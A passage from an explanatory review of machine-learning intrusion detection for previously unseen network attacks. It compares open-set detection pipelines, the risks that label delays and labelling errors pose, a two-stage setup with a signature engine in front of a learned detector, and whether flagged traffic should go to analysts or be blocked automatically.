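2. Separate suspected attacks that resemble known types from those that do not.
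3. Name the known attacks with an ordinary classifier.
4. Collect the unknown ones, label some of them and retrain the classifier with the new classes.

They tested each step on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset with normal traffic and 14 types of attack, and varied which types were known. The best models included a Gaussian mixture, which describes traffic as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and the local outlier factor, which flags flows that lie in sparser regions than their neighbours do.

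| Step | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or attack | Gaussian mixture | Flagged 100% of attacks and 9.5% of normal flows |
| Known or unknown attack | Gaussian mixture | Recognised 81.3% of known attacks as known |
| Known or unknown attack | Local outlier factor | Recognised 88.2% of unknown attacks as unknown |
| Name of the known attack | Random forest | Macro F1 of 0.941 |
| Learning ten new types at once | Self-training | Macro F1 of 0.886 |

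The abstract gives 0.8995 as the macro F1 score for the last step, but in the detailed results that number is the accuracy.

For the last step, Lian and Guerra-Manzanares compared two ways to reduce human effort. In active learning, an expert labels the flows the model is least sure about. In self-training, the model starts from a few flows that people have labelled, labels others itself, and keeps the labels it is most confident about. When ten of the 14 types were new, self-training had a macro F1 score of 0.886, against 0.830 for active learning. When new types arrived in several batches, the score fell from 0.913 at the first step to 0.885 at the last if the model kept its own labels, and to 0.864 if it used only the human labels.

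These results are for separate steps, and errors would accumulate in a working system. The first step's threshold, the 5th percentile of the likelihood, should have flagged about 5% of normal flows but flagged almost twice as many. At that rate, 95,000 of every million normal flows would continue to the second step, which can only label them known or unknown attacks. Many might be labeled unknown, and these could easily outnumber real new attacks. The second step's two results also come from different models, so they do not show that one detector can achieve both.

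### Delays and wrong labels

A detector cannot learn a new attack until someone has labelled it. If a team reviews rejected flows daily and retrains weekly, an attack that lasts three days may be over before the model changes. Meanwhile, the detector keeps rejecting or mislabelling the attack's flows.

Late labels can still help a model detect the attacks that follow. Santillana took a version of VX-One trained on the Monday to Thursday traffic of CIC-IDS2017 and trained it further on labelled flows from Friday's distributed denial-of-service attack. One pass through the data raised its AUROC on that day's port scans from 0.56 to 0.80, and two passes raised it to 0.84. Four passes lowered it to 0.76, probably because the model overfitted to the denial-of-service traffic. Its probabilities remained as badly calibrated as before, so a threshold chosen earlier would still have been unreliable.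 Even labels for the new attack itself may not be enough, since retraining VX-One on examples of each new family left its rejection rate on this dataset at zero.

Wrong labels can do lasting damage if they are used for retraining or calibration. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) judged real alarms from their own network. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, but an error rate near one in six would matter. If an analyst marks a group of 2,000 attack flows as harmless, the next model learns to accept that attack. The same flows may also enter the calibration data and raise the threshold.

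Self-training carries a similar risk even when analysts make no mistakes. It retrains the model on its own most confident labels, which can be wrong when an unseen attack closely resembles a known class. Analysts also review only rejected traffic, so a team that reuses accepted traffic as benign training data will train the model to accept missed attacks with more confidence. Checking a random sample of accepted flows could reveal some of these errors, though rare attacks would seldom appear in it.

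### A signature engine in front of a learned detector

Rejected traffic would be easier to handle if another tool had already dealt with most known attacks. Santillana tested this by placing the signature engine Suricata in front of VX-One on the five days of traffic in CIC-IDS2017. The system raised an alarm if either stage flagged a flow.

The signatures reduced the work very little. With access to the payloads, Suricata flagged 2.2% of Tuesday's password-guessing flows and 2.2% of Wednesday's denial-of-service flows. On Friday it flagged 0.45% of the distributed flood and 0.06% of the port scans. It did much better on attacks with distinctive content, catching 36 of 37 Infiltration flows and the only Heartbleed flow. It also raised informational alerts on 2.2% to 4.8% of benign flows.

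How much the second stage recovered depended on its training data. When VX-One trained only on the earlier days, the two stages together detected an estimated 34% of Friday's attack flows, with 97% precision. Almost all the detected flows belonged to the flood, of which VX-One caught 77%. It could not label port scans, which were absent from its training data. When VX-One trained on a random sample of all five days, the estimate for Friday rose to 99.6%, but an operator facing a new attack would not have a model trained on examples of it.

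The next table uses the more favourable training. The numbers of false alarms are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Day | Attack flows | False alarms, approximately | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 800 | 0% |
| Tuesday | 13,832 | 600 | 95.8% |
| Wednesday | 251,722 | 800 | 99.7% |
| Thursday | 2,216 | 1,800 | 55.2% |
| Friday | 288,785 | 600 | 99.8% |

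False alarms from the two stages add up. On Monday, Suricata raised false alarms on 0.11% of flows, VX-One on about 0.04% and the combination on about 0.15%. Thursday had few web attacks, so false alarms on 0.4% of benign flows made up nearly half of all alarms.

The combined figures are estimates, because Santillana assumed that the two stages make mistakes independently. They also come from traffic reconstructed without payloads, on which Suricata raised far fewer false alarms than on the original packets. If informational alerts counted as alarms, even the lowest rate of 2.2% would add over 11,000 alarms on a day like Monday, although an operator could turn off many of the rules that produce these alerts.

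### Leads for analysts or automatic blocking

The main argument for automatic blocking is speed. A flood can take down a server within seconds, before an analyst can review a rejected flow, and the NCSC has warned that AI agents are making attacks faster. But a flow-based detector also reacts late, because it computes most of its features after the flow ends. It can block later traffic from the same source, which helps against a flood or a long scan but not against an attack that needs only one connection.

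Blocking rejected traffic would cut off legitimate users, because detectors also reject harmless new services. In the earlier example with 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, blocking every flagged flow would be justified only if the benefit of stopping one malicious flow outweighed the harm of wrongly blocking about 111 harmless ones. Treating flagged flows as leads for an analyst to investigate requires a much smaller benefit, since a false lead takes only a few minutes to check.

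Santillana's five days show that a safe blocking threshold would be hard to choose in advance. If at most 5% of blocked flows may be benign, the two-stage system could block 41.6% of Friday's flows, about the same share as were attacks. On Thursday, no threshold kept the benign share of blocked flows below 10%. On Monday, every blocked flow would have been benign. An operator cannot know beforehand which kind of day it will be. Santillana recommends treating the second stage as advisory on days like Thursday.

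Automation can also close alerts that look harmless. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close as benign and which to escalate as critical, and reports few missed attacks. Closing the benign alerts could make room in the queue for rejected flows. The system is less suited to judging the rejected flows themselves, because analysts have made no decisions about attacks they have never seen.

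The evidence therefore favours having analysts investigate rejected traffic, with the threshold set so that they can keep up with the volume. Automatic blocking is easier to justify when a precise signature identifies the attack. It is also easier to justify as a temporary limit on a source that is overloading a server, because delay would do harm and an operator can quickly reverse a mistake.
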